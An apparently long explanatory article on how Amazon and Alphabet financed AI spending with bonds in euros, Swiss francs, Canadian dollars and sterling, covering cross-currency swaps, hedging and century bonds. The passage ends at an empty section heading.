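At the end of the year, the company owes $115.50 if it borrows dollars, or €103 if it borrows €100. A bank will agree now to sell it those €103 at the end of the year, but at about $1.1214 per euro rather than $1.10. The euros then cost $115.50, the same as repaying the dollar loan.

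The bank has to charge about that much. At $1.10, anyone could borrow euros at 3%, lend dollars at 5%, fix the exchange rate and keep the difference without risk. Enough people would do this to move the price. Under this principle, which economists call covered interest parity, the risk-free cost of money should be the same in every currency once a borrower has fixed the exchange rate.

In practice the cost isn't quite the same. If the bank charged $1.1235 per euro, the €103 would cost about $115.72, and the company would pay 5.2% for its dollars instead of 5%. This difference of 0.2 percentage points is the cross-currency basis. Traders would quote it as minus 20 basis points, where the minus sign means that dollars obtained this way cost more than dollars borrowed directly.

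The basis was close to zero for the main currencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Wenxin Du, Alexander Tepper and Adrien Verdelhan showed in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2018) that it persistently differed from zero afterwards. Banks could in theory make money by closing the gap, but the trade takes up space on their balance sheets, and post-crisis rules made that space expensive. The paper also found that the gap widens at the end of each quarter, when banks report their balance sheets, which fits this explanation.

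### Turning a sterling bond into dollar debt

For a bond that lasts many years, a company would normally use a cross-currency swap. If Amazon wanted to turn the £1 billion 19-year tranche into dollar debt, the swap would work like this:

1. At the start, Amazon hands the £1 billion to a bank and receives about $1.355 billion, at the exchange rate of that day.
2. Every year, the bank pays Amazon about £67 million, which Amazon passes on to its bondholders. In return, Amazon pays the bank interest in dollars.
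3. In September 2045, Amazon gives the bank $1.355 billion and gets £1 billion back, with which it repays the bondholders.

Both sides fixed the final amounts at the beginning, so the exchange rate in 2045 makes no difference to Amazon, which in effect has a dollar loan.

The rate on that loan depends on the swap rates of the two currencies. A swap rate is the fixed rate that banks will exchange for the overnight rate over a given number of years. Banks price their hedges from swap rates, so the calculation uses Amazon's spread over the swap rate rather than over the government bond yield.

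The two spreads can differ a lot. Amazon's 12-year franc bond pays 95 basis points over the swap rate but 124 over Swiss government bonds, because the Swiss government borrows at 29 basis points below the swap rate. In Britain, long-dated gilts have for years yielded more than swaps, so the spread over gilts is the smaller of the two. Amazon's 19-year sterling bond came at 93 basis points over gilts and its 2046 dollar bond traded at 97 over Treasuries, but these similar spreads don't mean that its credit cost the same in both markets.

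Call Amazon's spread over the sterling swap rate s and the basis b. On its sterling bond, Amazon pays the sterling swap rate plus s. Through the swap, it receives the sterling swap rate plus b and pays the dollar swap rate. The sterling swap rate cancels out, which leaves:

cost in dollars ≈ dollar swap rate + s − b

When b is negative, subtracting it adds to the cost.

The example below uses the yield Amazon agreed to in September. The two swap rates and the basis are illustrative, not market rates from that day.

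| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Yield on the 19-year sterling bond | 6.70% |
| Sterling swap rate (illustrative) | 5.10% |
| Spread over the sterling swap rate | 160 bp |
| Cross-currency basis (illustrative) | −10 bp |
| Spread over the dollar swap rate | 170 bp |
| Dollar swap rate (illustrative) | 4.80% |
| Cost in dollars | 6.50% |

Amazon would pay the bank about $88 million a year on its $1.355 billion. The headline rate drops from 6.7% to 6.5%, but Amazon saves money only if a 19-year dollar bond sold on the same day would have cost more than 6.5%.

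If Treasuries of that maturity yielded 5.50%, a direct dollar bond would cost the same as the swapped sterling bond at a spread of 100 basis points over Treasuries. Amazon's 2046 dollar bond traded at a spread of 97 basis points in July, so the two would cost almost the same. If Amazon had needed to pay dollar investors an extra 10 to 15 basis points, sterling would have been cheaper by around 10. But with a cross-currency basis of minus 30 instead of minus 10, the dollar bond would have been cheaper even with that premium.

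These differences are small in money terms. Ten basis points on this tranche is about $1.4 million a year. But they are also about as large as the premium Amazon paid in July, so demand for its dollar bonds could easily determine which currency is cheaper to borrow in.

The formula leaves out a few costs. The bank takes the risk that Amazon will fail to pay at some point in the 19 years, and either charges for it or asks for collateral. If the pound fell by 10%, Amazon's swap on this tranche would lose roughly $136 million in value, and Amazon might have to hand over cash or securities to cover the loss. A shorter swap would reduce these charges but leave the later years unhedged.

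The formula also treats a basis point paid in pounds as equal to one paid in dollars. That is nearly true when interest rates in the two currencies are similar, but quite wrong for francs. Twelve years of payments are worth much more today at a franc swap rate of about 0.7% than at a dollar rate of 4.8%, so the 95-basis-point spread on the 12-year franc bond would become about 121 basis points in dollars even with a basis of zero. Low-rate currencies therefore lose more of their apparent advantage than the formula suggests.

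These savings also tend to shrink. In *Credit Migration and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (2020), Gordon Liao compared bonds in different currencies and found that the gap between euro and dollar credit spreads moves closely with the basis. Companies' borrowing connects the two. When investors accept lower spreads in euros, American companies sell euro bonds and swap the money into dollars. The bond sales push euro spreads up, and the demand for dollars makes the basis more negative, so the next company saves less. A hyperscaler that borrows billions at a time could eliminate much of the saving by itself.

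### Debt in a currency the company earns

A company can also use a natural hedge, which means paying foreign debt from income in the same currency, without a swap. John Bai, a finance professor at Northeastern University, told Marketplace that it makes sense for a company with a lot of euro revenue to borrow in the same region. If the euro rises, the debt costs more in dollars, but the company's European sales also bring in more dollars.

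Amazon did this with its first euro bonds. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly accounts for January to March, classes the €14.5 billion of bonds as "net investment hedges" of its foreign businesses. The same note to the accounts describes no derivatives other than energy contracts, so Amazon does not appear to have swapped the euros into dollars.

The hedge label affects where gains and losses appear. Suppose Amazon's euro-based businesses own warehouses and inventory worth €14.5 billion more than they owe, and Amazon has €14.5 billion of euro bonds. If the euro rises from $1.15 to $1.20, the net assets and the bond debt each grow by $725 million in dollar terms. Amazon records both changes directly in shareholders' equity, where they cancel out. Without the hedge label, the loss on the bonds would reduce reported profit, while the gain on the net assets would still go into equity.

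The euro notes did not offset Amazon's translation loss in the first quarter, mostly because of timing. Amazon recorded an after-tax loss of $85 million on the notes, which were outstanding only for the last few weeks of the quarter, when the euro rose slightly. It also recorded a $764 million loss on the translation of its foreign businesses, a figure that covers all three months and many other currencies. The notes and the foreign businesses should offset each other better over a full year.

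The accounts cover a period that ended more than five months before the sterling sale, so they cannot settle whether Amazon hedged its sterling notes. Treating them like the euro notes would be the obvious choice. If Amazon did leave the debt unhedged, a 10% rise in the pound would have this effect:

| | At $1.355 per pound | At $1.491 per pound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of £4.25bn | $5.76bn | $6.34bn | $576m |
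| Yearly interest of about £250m | $339m | $373m | $34m |

The $576 million is about 2% of Amazon's third-quarter operating income. A 10% fall in the pound would reduce the debt by the same amount. Either way, the change affects Amazon's cash only as the bonds mature, the last of them in 2045.

Amazon takes in far more pounds from its British sales than it owes in interest on its sterling bonds. Those sales were about $38 billion in 2024, and the yearly interest is less than 1% of that.

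Amazon's sales in pounds, however, are a bigger number than its actual hedge against sterling debt, because it also spends pounds on British wages, rent and goods, and only what is left over can pay lenders. Its International segment, which covers the online shops outside North America, had sales of $39.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 22% of Amazon's total. The segment's operating income was $1.4 billion, or 6% of Amazon's total, which is a margin of about 3.6%.

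At that margin, British sales of $38 billion would leave a surplus of about $1.4 billion a year. Interest on the sterling bonds would take a quarter of that, and repaying the £1.25 billion of three-year bonds due in 2029 would take more than a year's surplus. The actual surplus is probably larger, because British sales include AWS, which keeps more than a third of its revenue as operating profit. Amazon could also repay those bonds by selling new ones in pounds. Its British income therefore looks like a comfortable hedge for the interest and an adequate one for the principal.

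Whether Amazon needs to convert the pounds it borrows into dollars also depends on what it buys. In June 2025 it announced plans to invest £40 billion in Britain over three years. It doesn't need to convert the pounds it spends on British buildings and wages, and that spending pays for assets that should earn pounds later. But chipmakers generally price AI chips in dollars, even for data centres in Britain.

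Currency movements have recently helped Amazon as a borrower. Amazon says exchange rates took $0.9 billion off its third-quarter sales compared with a year earlier, which means that foreign currencies had on the whole weakened against the dollar. Weaker currencies also make foreign debt cheaper to repay in dollars. Guy LeBas, a strategist at the investment firm Janney Montgomery Scott, is referring to this effect when he calls borrowing in euros "an easy way to reduce the volatility".

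Amazon can't both keep its sterling bonds as a natural hedge and swap them into dollars, though. If it swaps them, it fixes their cost in dollars but exposes its British profits to the exchange rate again. If it keeps the debt in pounds, the 6.5% in the example above is useful only for comparison with dollar bonds. Amazon's treatment of the euro notes suggests that it was not mainly trying to get cheaper dollars.

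### Lenders who want a particular maturity

Investors in one country may accept maturities that investors elsewhere are reluctant to buy. Britain's insurers and pension schemes are the usual example, and the prices of Amazon's bonds somewhat support the idea. In September, the spread over gilts was only three basis points wider on Amazon's 19-year sterling bonds than on its 12-year ones. But in July, Bank of America found that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest dollar bonds, more than Skiba's estimate for the sale as a whole.

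Of the markets for which spreads are available, the franc market is the least favorable for long-term borrowing. Amazon paid 85 basis points over the franc swap rate to borrow for 9 years and 95 to borrow for 12. The comparison with sterling is inexact because sterling spreads are measured against gilts rather than swaps, but it suggests stronger demand for long bonds in Britain.

However, Amazon can borrow long-term without British lenders. It has sold dollar bonds that mature in 2065 and euro bonds that mature in 2064. The notes it had outstanding at the end of 2025, all in dollars, had an average of 14.1 years left, while the sterling bonds average less than 10. If long maturities had been the main attraction, Amazon would probably have made the 19-year sterling bond larger than £1 billion.

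## Amazon's earlier bonds in euros, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars

Before borrowing in pounds, Amazon raised about $30 billion within three months in three other foreign currencies, all new to it. It sold bonds worth €14.5 billion in March 2026, 2.82 billion Swiss francs in May and C$14 billion in June. The euro and Canadian dollar sales were the largest by any company in those currencies, and the Swiss franc sale fell just short of the record. In the Canadian dollar sale, unlike in the later sterling sale, the longest tranche was the largest.

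Amazon used much of its existing paperwork to borrow in the new currencies. It sold the euro and Canadian dollar bonds under a registration filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 6 February, which allows a company to sell many kinds of bonds later without filing a new registration each time. Both sets of bonds fall under a contract with bondholders that dates from 2012. A company with such documents in place can enter a new market within days.

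### Eight euro bonds in the middle of a war

Amazon announced its first euro bond sale the day after oil prices jumped by 30% because of the war in the Middle East. No company sold new bonds in the United States on the day of the jump, Monday 9 March. Markets steadied overnight, and Amazon announced the euro sale together with a dollar sale at about 7:30 on Tuesday morning in New York, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026).

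By then it was too late to price the euro bonds that day, so the banks sold the dollar bonds on Tuesday and the euro bonds on Wednesday. Alphabet had done the reverse in February, opening its sterling and franc sales before the day began in New York. Selling the dollar bonds first exposed Amazon's euro sale to overnight war news. A banker on the deal told IFR that the banks accepted this risk because a dollar sale would do more to set the tone.

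Amazon had aimed to raise at least €10 billion from its euro bond sale, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*, and ended up raising €14.5 billion. The sizes and coupons come from Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the SEC.

| Repayment year | Size | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | €1.75bn | floating |
| 2028 | €1.25bn | 2.8% |
| 2030 | €2bn | 3.1% |
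| 2032 | €2.25bn | 3.35% |
| 2035 | €2.5bn | 3.7% |
| 2039 | €2.25bn | 4.05% |
| 2045 | €1.25bn | 4.45% |
| 2064 | €1.25bn | 4.85% |

The interest on a floating-rate bond changes every few months with a short-term market rate, so its price hardly moves when interest rates rise. That would have appealed to investors who expected higher oil prices to push up inflation, and it may be why Amazon sold more of the floating-rate bond than of the fixed-rate one due in the same year.

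Amazon pays about €472 million a year in interest on the seven fixed-rate tranches, an average rate of 3.7%. Investors paid €14.473 billion for the €14.5 billion of bonds, or about €99.81 per €100, so the yields were on average slightly above the coupons. The banks kept about €26 million of that, roughly half of what IFR had expected them to earn.

Long-term borrowing cost Amazon surprisingly little more than medium-term borrowing. The coupon rises by 1.25 percentage points between the 2-year and the 13-year bond, but by only 0.4 points between the 19-year and the 38-year bond. Amazon sold only €1.25 billion of each of the latter two, so it pays €5 million a year more on the 2064 bond than on the 2045 one and can keep the money for twice as long. Few investors want to lend to a company for 38 years, so a much larger tranche would probably have needed a higher coupon.

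Amazon's coupons reflect both the general level of euro interest rates and its own spread, so they don't show on their own what investors thought of the company. A comparison with Alphabet is more useful, and GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) reports that Amazon paid somewhat more. That would be unsurprising for such a large sale in such a week. Amazon also had heavier spending plans, since it was preparing to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on top of its data centres. Some of the money from the March sales may have gone into shares rather than buildings.

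### Why Amazon split the euro sale into eight

The simplest reason for eight tranches is the amount Amazon was borrowing. If it had sold one €14.5 billion bond, it would have needed enough investors who all wanted the same maturity, and it would have had to repay everything on a single day. With eight tranches, the most it has to repay in any one year is €3 billion, in 2028.

Offering eight maturities also let Amazon reach more kinds of lender. It raised €9 billion, or 62% of the total, from the four tranches due from 2030 to 2039, which suit general corporate bond funds and some insurers.

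IFR puts combined orders for the dollar and euro bonds at the equivalent of $158 billion. Transport Topics reported dollar orders of about $126 billion, which leaves $32 billion for the euro bonds. Bank of America later estimated dollar orders at 3.2 times the size of the deal, or about $118 billion, which would leave $40 billion for the euro bonds. Euro orders were therefore probably between €28 billion and €34 billion, or 1.9 to 2.4 times the bonds on offer. That ratio is lower than for the dollar bonds, but Amazon sold almost 50% more euro bonds than it had first planned.

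Reuters' *Amazon issues record-setting Canadian dollar-denominated corporate bond deal* (2026) describes the euro sale as the largest by a company. *Corporate Credit Notably Resilient to Formidable Structural Headwinds* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, calls it the largest euro financing of any kind, but the European Union has sold more than €14.5 billion of bonds in a day. Together with the dollar bonds, the sale also broke the record set by the American telephone company Verizon, which borrowed $49 billion in 2013.

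### Swiss francs at less than 1%

Amazon set the terms of its Swiss bonds on 12 May and issued them on 28 May. The bonds came in six tranches, a record number for a sale in francs, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026). The details below are from cash.ch, a Swiss financial news site.

| Repayment year | Size | Coupon | Spread over swaps | Spread over Swiss government bonds |
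|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | CHF 900m | 0.835% | 55 bp | 69 bp |
| 2032 | CHF 585m | 1.2% | 75 bp | 95 bp |
| 2035 | CHF 475m | 1.4475% | 85 bp | 109 bp |
| 2038 | CHF 390m | 1.675% | 95 bp | 124 bp |
| 2044 | CHF 245m | 1.9389% | 108 bp | 138 bp |
| 2051 | CHF 225m | 2.0825% | 118 bp | 153 bp |

The Swiss coupons aren't round numbers because the banks sold every tranche at exactly 100% of face value, which makes the coupon equal to the yield. In its euro and Canadian sales, Amazon chose round coupons and adjusted the price to make up the difference between coupon and yield.

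Interest on the whole sale comes to about CHF 37 million a year, or 1.3%. That is about $48 million a year on $3.6 billion, before any change in the exchange rate. Amazon's sterling bonds raised about 60% more but cost seven times as much in yearly interest.

The Swiss government's low borrowing costs explain most of this. Subtracting the spreads from the coupons shows that the government would have paid only about 0.15% to borrow for 3 years and 0.55% for 25. Investors buy the franc as a haven in times of trouble. A strong franc keeps imports cheap, which holds down inflation and lets the central bank keep interest rates low.

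Amazon pays very little interest in francs, but most of it compensates investors for lending to Amazon instead of the government. Amazon's spread is 83% of the yield on the three-year franc bond and 73% on the 25-year franc bond, compared with about a tenth on the three-year sterling bond.

This makes the bonds attractive to Swiss investors. A pension fund that puts CHF 10 million into three-year government bonds would earn about CHF 14,500 a year, while the same amount in Amazon bonds would earn CHF 83,500. Swiss pension funds and insurers owe their clients francs, and hedging a dollar bond would take away most of its extra income. The Amazon bonds give them almost six times the government's rate from an AA-rated borrower, with no currency to hedge.

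Small investors also trade Swiss franc bonds. Amazon listed its bonds on the Swiss exchange, where people and institutions can buy and sell through a public order book. In June 2026, investors made 17,602 trades in franc bonds through the order book, worth a total of CHF 902 million, according to SIX Swiss Exchange's *Fixed Income Market Report* (2026). The average trade was about CHF 51,000. Larger investors mostly trade privately and report to the exchange afterwards, and those trades averaged about CHF 860,000.

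Selling bonds in a market with many small buyers takes many banks. Amazon used 21 for this sale, though it was only about a fifth the size of the euro one. BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan led the sale and the other eighteen helped them, according to Homburger (2026), the law firm that advised Amazon.

Bloomberg gives no total for the orders, but reports that the banks increased the size of the sale several times while taking orders. The banks also set the final spreads near the middle of their initial ranges. If demand had far exceeded the bonds on offer, they could have pushed the spreads to the bottom of those ranges. Amazon seems to have used the strong demand mainly to borrow more rather than to pay less interest.

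The market still limited how much Amazon could borrow at longer maturities. Amazon sold less of each longer bond, from CHF 900 million for 3 years down to CHF 225 million for 25, and more than half of the money is due within six years. The terms allow Amazon to add to any of the six bonds later, so it can raise a few hundred million francs more when investors are able to buy more, without issuing a new bond that has yet to trade.

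Alphabet's sale of CHF 3.055 billion in February was slightly larger. Bankers and investors then began to talk of company bond sales in francs passing CHF 25 billion for the year, far above normal, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Bond Market Eyes Blowout Sales Boosted by Alphabet’s Debut* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet, with one sale each, would account for almost a quarter of that total.

### Selling maple bonds in Canada

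Bonds that foreign companies sell in Canada in Canadian dollars are called maple bonds. Alphabet had set a record for any company bond in the currency in May, with C$8.5 billion. On Monday 8 June, Amazon beat it by nearly two-thirds. Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026) gives the final terms:

| Repayment date | Size | Coupon | Yield | Spread over Canadian government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
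| June 2029 | C$1.25bn | 3.4% | 3.423% | 40 bp |
| June 2031 | C$2.5bn | 3.7% | 3.714% | 50 bp |
| June 2033 | C$2bn | 4.0% | 4.025% | 65 bp |
| June 2036 | C$3.5bn | 4.35% | 4.375% | 80 bp |
| June 2056 | C$4.75bn | 5.0% | 5.028% | 110 bp |

The document also shows how banks measure a spread when no government bond matures on the same day as the company's bond. Amazon's shortest bond is due on 12 June 2029. The nearest Canadian government bonds are due in March and September 2029, so the banks drew a straight line between their two yields to get a June figure of 3.023%. Adding Amazon's spread of 0.40 points gives the bond's yield of 3.423%.

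In Canada, Amazon sold the bonds through a private placement, without publishing a Canadian prospectus, the long document required for a public offer. It sold only to buyers who are supposed to need less protection, broadly institutions and very rich individuals. In the United States, the same bonds were a registered public offering.

Selling the bonds privately makes them harder to resell within Canada. Under the standard rule, a holder must wait until four months and a day after the company becomes a "reporting issuer", meaning one that files regular accounts with Canadian regulators. Amazon does not intend to become one, so the wait would never end. Holders therefore rely on exemptions, such as the one for sales to other qualified investors. This is little trouble for a pension fund, but ordinary savers can own the bonds only through a fund.

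The rest of the arrangement mixes Canadian and American practice. The bonds settle through Canada's securities depository, and three of Canada's largest banks ran the sale with J.P. Morgan. But New York law governs the contract, and Amazon has not listed the bonds on any Canadian exchange.

### An index rule and a good week in June

Much of the demand in Canada arose because the main Canadian bond index, the FTSE Canada Universe Bond Index, began including new maple bonds early in 2025. Funds that track the index have to hold roughly what it holds, whatever their managers think of AI. Managers who only measure their performance against the index also have a reason to buy, because leaving out a large borrower amounts to betting against it. After a single day of borrowing, Amazon was on course to be among the ten largest companies in the Canadian investment-grade market, according to Transport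 Topics' *Amazon Sells C$14 Billion in Bonds, Sets Canadian Record*.

Canadian investors also wanted to diversify. Banks, pipelines and utilities dominate Canada's corporate bond market, which has few large technology borrowers. Before the hyperscalers arrived, a C$7.15 billion sale for the Coastal GasLink pipeline was considered enormous.

The date also helped, because the bank CIBC expected investors to receive more than C$20 billion of coupon payments in the first half of June, most of which they would want to reinvest. Amazon's sale could have taken up to 70% of that money.

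Funds that follow the index especially needed longer bonds. Bonds leave the index as they approach maturity, so the remaining ones are longer on average. The usual measure is duration, which is roughly the average time until a bond's payments arrive and also indicates how much its price moves when yields change. The index's duration was due to rise by 0.165 years, or about two months, in the first half of June, a large increase for such a short time.

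A fund with C$1 billion that wanted to keep up could replace about C$12 million of two-year bonds with 30-year bonds. The trade is small for one fund, but many funds had to make a similar one at the same time. Amazon's C$4.75 billion tranche supplied bonds they could buy.

### A market close to its limit

Orders passed C$28 billion, twice the amount Amazon sold. That ratio is respectable, but it is the lowest among Amazon's foreign-currency bond sales for which there are firm figures. The banks cut the spread on the 30-year tranche by only about 5 basis points, compared with 15 to 17 across the sterling sale three months later. The 5-basis-point cut saves Amazon about C$2.4 million a year on the 30-year tranche.

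If Amazon had borrowed only as much as Alphabet, the same orders would have covered the sale more than three times. It evidently preferred borrowing the extra C$5.5 billion to getting a lower spread.

The 30-year tranche alone was worth about $3.4 billion, almost as much as the entire Swiss sale. Etienne Bordeleau, a portfolio manager at Ninepoint Partners, compared it with the Canadian government's auctions of 30-year bonds, which are usually C$3 billion. Amazon's tranche was more than 50% larger. Bordeleau said it was "no surprise" that this distorted the market, according to Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale*.

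On the day of the sale, long-dated Canadian government bonds did much worse than US Treasuries, and some investors had probably sold them to pay for Amazon's bonds. The banks set Amazon's yield at 110 basis points above the yield on a government bond due in 2057. If the sale pushed up the government bond's yield, the size of Amazon's borrowing raised its interest costs without widening the spread. Every basis point on the 30-year tranche costs Amazon C$475,000 a year.

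Company bonds weakened too, with their spreads over government bonds widening by 2 or 3 basis points after the sale as fund managers sold long utility bonds and Alphabet's notes to make room for Amazon's. If Amazon's new 30-year bond moved with the market, its holders lost less than C$0.50 per C$100 of face value. Wealth Professional puts the average spread afterwards at 84.5 basis points, more than 30% below its five-year average, so Canadian companies could still borrow on good terms. Amazon's Canadian bonds fell again in July, when its next dollar bond sale pushed down the price of its debt in both countries.

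### How much Amazon took from each market

The euro sale was by far the largest when converted to dollars, but probably the smallest relative to the size of its market. Companies sell several hundred billion euros of bonds in an ordinary year, so €14.5 billion is likely to be less than 5% of a year's supply. Investors also kept buying other borrowers' bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Amazon's €14.5bn money magnet redefines what is possible in credit* (2026).

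Amazon borrowed far more in Switzerland and Canada relative to the size of those markets. Its franc bonds equal about 11% of the CHF 25 billion that companies might sell in a record year, and a larger share of a normal year's sales. In Canada, Wealth Professional reports that maple bond sales had reached at least C$33.8 billion for 2026, equal to nearly a third of all domestic company borrowing in 2025. Those figures imply a 2025 total of slightly over C$100 billion, and Amazon's single sale would equal about 13% of that. Amazon accounted for around 40% of the maple bonds sold in 2026 up to that point, and Amazon and Alphabet together accounted for two-thirds.

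It is hard to say whether Amazon strained the Swiss or the Canadian market more. The strain might have been greater in Switzerland if Amazon's borrowing is compared with a normal year's bond sales in francs. But the signs of strain are clearer in Canada, where government and company bonds both fell and the banks had little room to cut the spread. Amazon had also borrowed almost three times as much in Canada, in dollar terms, as in Switzerland.

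The maturities differ less than the markets do, apart from Canada:

| Sale | Amount in dollars | Average maturity | Due within six years | Due in about 18 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro, March | $16.8bn | 10.4 years | 50% | 17% |
| Swiss franc, May | $3.6bn | 8.9 years | 53% | 17% |
| Canadian dollar, June | $10.0bn | 14.8 years | 27% | 34% |
| Sterling, September | $5.8bn | 9.6 years | 53% | 24% |

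In euros and francs, Amazon offered bonds to suit almost every kind of lender, apparently to reach as many buyers as possible. It borrowed about half the money for six years or less and sold only small tranches of very long bonds. The Canadian sale is the only one that Amazon clearly shaped around a particular group of buyers, the Canadian funds that needed 10-year and 30-year bonds that month. It had fewer tranches, with none between those two maturities, and raised most of its money at them.

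The longest Canadian bond was attractive to Amazon because its 5.0% coupon was well below the 5.65% the company had agreed to in March on 20-year dollar bonds, although hedging the currency would narrow or remove that gap. Amazon borrowed C$4.75 billion and will pay C$237.5 million a year in interest until 2056, or about C$7.1 billion in total.

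## Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond and its sales in yen and other currencies

Alphabet borrowed £5.5 billion in sterling on 10 February 2026, breaking the £3 billion record for a company's sterling bond sale that National Grid set in 2016. It has until 2126 to repay £1 billion of that, while Amazon's longest Canadian bond is due in 2056.

Alphabet sold the sterling bonds alongside Swiss franc bonds, the day after it sold $20 billion of dollar bonds. Together the sales raised almost $32 billion in less than 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026). The sterling terms come from *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), by Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb.

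| Repayment year | Size | Coupon | Yearly interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £750m | 4.125% | £31m |
| 2032 | £1.25bn | 4.625% | £58m |
| 2041 | £1.25bn | 5.5% | £69m |
| 2058 | £1.25bn | 5.875% | £73m |
| 2126 | £1bn | 6.125% | £61m |

Alphabet pays about £292 million a year in interest on all the bonds in the sale, an average rate of 5.3%. Their average maturity is more than 30 years, or about 15 without the 100-year bond.

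Investors ordered £9.5 billion of the 100-year bond and about £30 billion across all five tranches, according to City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears*. Orders for the other four tranches were about £20.5 billion, or 4.6 times what Alphabet sold in them. The 100-year bond therefore explains only part of the gap between Alphabet's order book and Amazon's.

Alphabet borrowed more as the orders came in. TechRepublic's *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push* reported from Bloomberg data that the banks had at first expected a 100-year tranche of £750 million, with £5.75 billion of orders.

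Bloomberg gives a spread over gilts of 45 basis points for the shortest tranche and 120 for the longest, the 100-year bond. City AM puts the 100-year bond 70 basis points above the 30-year gilt. Both figures can be right, because no gilt lasts 100 years and the spread depends on which gilt the banks choose for comparison. The bond yielded 6.05%, so the 30-year gilt must have yielded about 5.35% and the gilt Bloomberg used about 4.85%. Bloomberg describes that gilt as a 10-year one, but it was more likely one of the longest gilts, some of which have low coupons and yield less than the 30-year gilt.

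### Who lends for a hundred years

Before Alphabet, only Oxford University, the Wellcome Trust (a medical charity) and the French energy company EDF had sold 100-year bonds in sterling. Governments and universities dominate the market worldwide because they are likely to still exist in a century. A company may be taken over or its products may become obsolete long before then. Google was 27 years old at the time of the sale, and the average S&P 500 company lasts 15 years, according to figures from the accounting firm EY in GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026).

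A few companies have sold century bonds, including Motorola and IBM in the 1990s. More recent sellers were mostly railways and universities, according to City AM's *Will Alphabet's century bond start a new trend?*. Canadian Pacific sold $900 million in 2015, and Norfolk Southern sold $600 million in 2021. Sales grew while interest rates were very low and mostly stopped after 2022, when central banks raised rates.

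Life insurers, pension funds and endowments are the most likely buyers of Alphabet's 100-year bond. Nicholas Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors says in RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges* that these investors have few long-term corporate bonds to choose from. Sterling is one of the few markets where bonds of 50 to 100 years "reliably find buyers", according to MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'*.

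Funds that track a bond index also had a reason to buy some of the five tranches. Jack Daley, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, expected large demand partly because a sale of this size would make up more of the index, according to Gulf Times' *Alphabet seeks $9.4bn from pound, Swiss franc bond sales*.

An insurer mainly wants an asset that gains value when interest rates fall, as its pension liabilities do, so none of these buyers needs a view on Alphabet's prospects in 2126. A 100-year bond gains more from a fall in rates than a 19-year one.

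### How far the price moves

The prices below are for hypothetical bonds that pay a 6% coupon once a year. An investor buys each bond at £100, and yields immediately rise or fall by one percentage point.

| Bond | Price if yields rise to 7% | Price if yields fall to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year | £97.38 | £102.72 |
| 19-year | £89.66 | £112.09 |
| 30-year | £87.59 | £115.37 |
| 100-year | £85.73 | £119.85 |

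When yields rise by one percentage point, the 19-year bond loses about 10.3% of its value and the 100-year bond about 14.3%. The 100-year bond lasts more than five times as long but loses only about 1.4 times as much, because money due in the distant future is worth very little today. At a 6% yield, the £100 due in 2126 is worth 29p. The first 30 years of interest are worth about £82.60, and all later payments are worth about £17.40.

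Piers Ronan of Truist Securities also says in RTÉ's report that the 100-year bond is not much riskier than a 30-year one if interest rates change. The table supports this, showing a loss of 14.3% for the 100-year bond and 12.4% for the 30-year one.

The 100-year bond also gains more from a one-point fall in yields (£19.85) than it loses from a one-point rise (£14.27). Traders call this convexity, and it is strongest in the longest bonds. The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?* quotes a researcher who puts the gain from a one-point fall at 40 to 50%. That is far too high for a bond with a 6% coupon, although a century bond sold when rates were near 2% could gain even more.

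The same article says a fund can also combine century bonds with 10-year bonds, which are easier to sell than 20- to 50-year bonds. In an invented example, a fund wants its £100 million to respond to small changes in interest rates as 19-year bonds would. It could put about £41 million into 100-year bonds and £59 million into 10-year ones.

### Lending to a technology company until 2126

Alex Ralph, who helps run a bond fund at Nedgroup Investments, told Bloomberg that such a long loan would be hard to justify for most companies, especially one in an industry that changes so much. Song Jin Lee, a strategist at HSBC, expects the AI sector to survive but calls its "relative pecking order" unpredictable. Motorola, for example, was a leading maker of mobile phones when it sold its century bond in 1997, but it split in two in 2011, and Google bought the phone business the following year.

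The terms give lenders little protection if Alphabet changes. Bonds often come with covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as to keep its operating income above some multiple of its interest bill. Analysts at the research firm Covenant Review wrote that Alphabet's bonds have "no meaningful restrictive covenants", although other large technology companies accept some. Alphabet's subsidiaries do not guarantee the bonds, and later lenders could get a claim that ranks ahead of the bondholders' claim. These weaknesses may matter little over three years, but over a hundred years a future management could borrow far more or sell Google's best businesses.

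But a lender does not need Alphabet to last a century. If the company paid interest for 50 years and then collapsed, leaving nothing for bondholders, the missed payments would be worth only about £5.40 today per £100 lent, assuming a 6% yield. A collapse in the 2030s would cost lenders much more, but they can judge that risk about as well as they can for a 10-year bond.

Assuming the same 40% recovery as in the Amazon example, a spread of 70 basis points a year would cover a yearly default chance of about 1.2%, or roughly two chances in three of default over a century. That leaves a large margin for error for a company rated AA+ by S&P, even after allowing for the difficulty of selling the bond.

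Inflation is probably a greater danger to long-term holders than default. If prices rise by 2% a year, £100 in 2126 will buy what about £14 buys now, and each interest payment will buy less than the one before. Pension funds that owe fixed sums can accept this more easily than savers who want to keep their spending power.

### How earlier century bonds turned out

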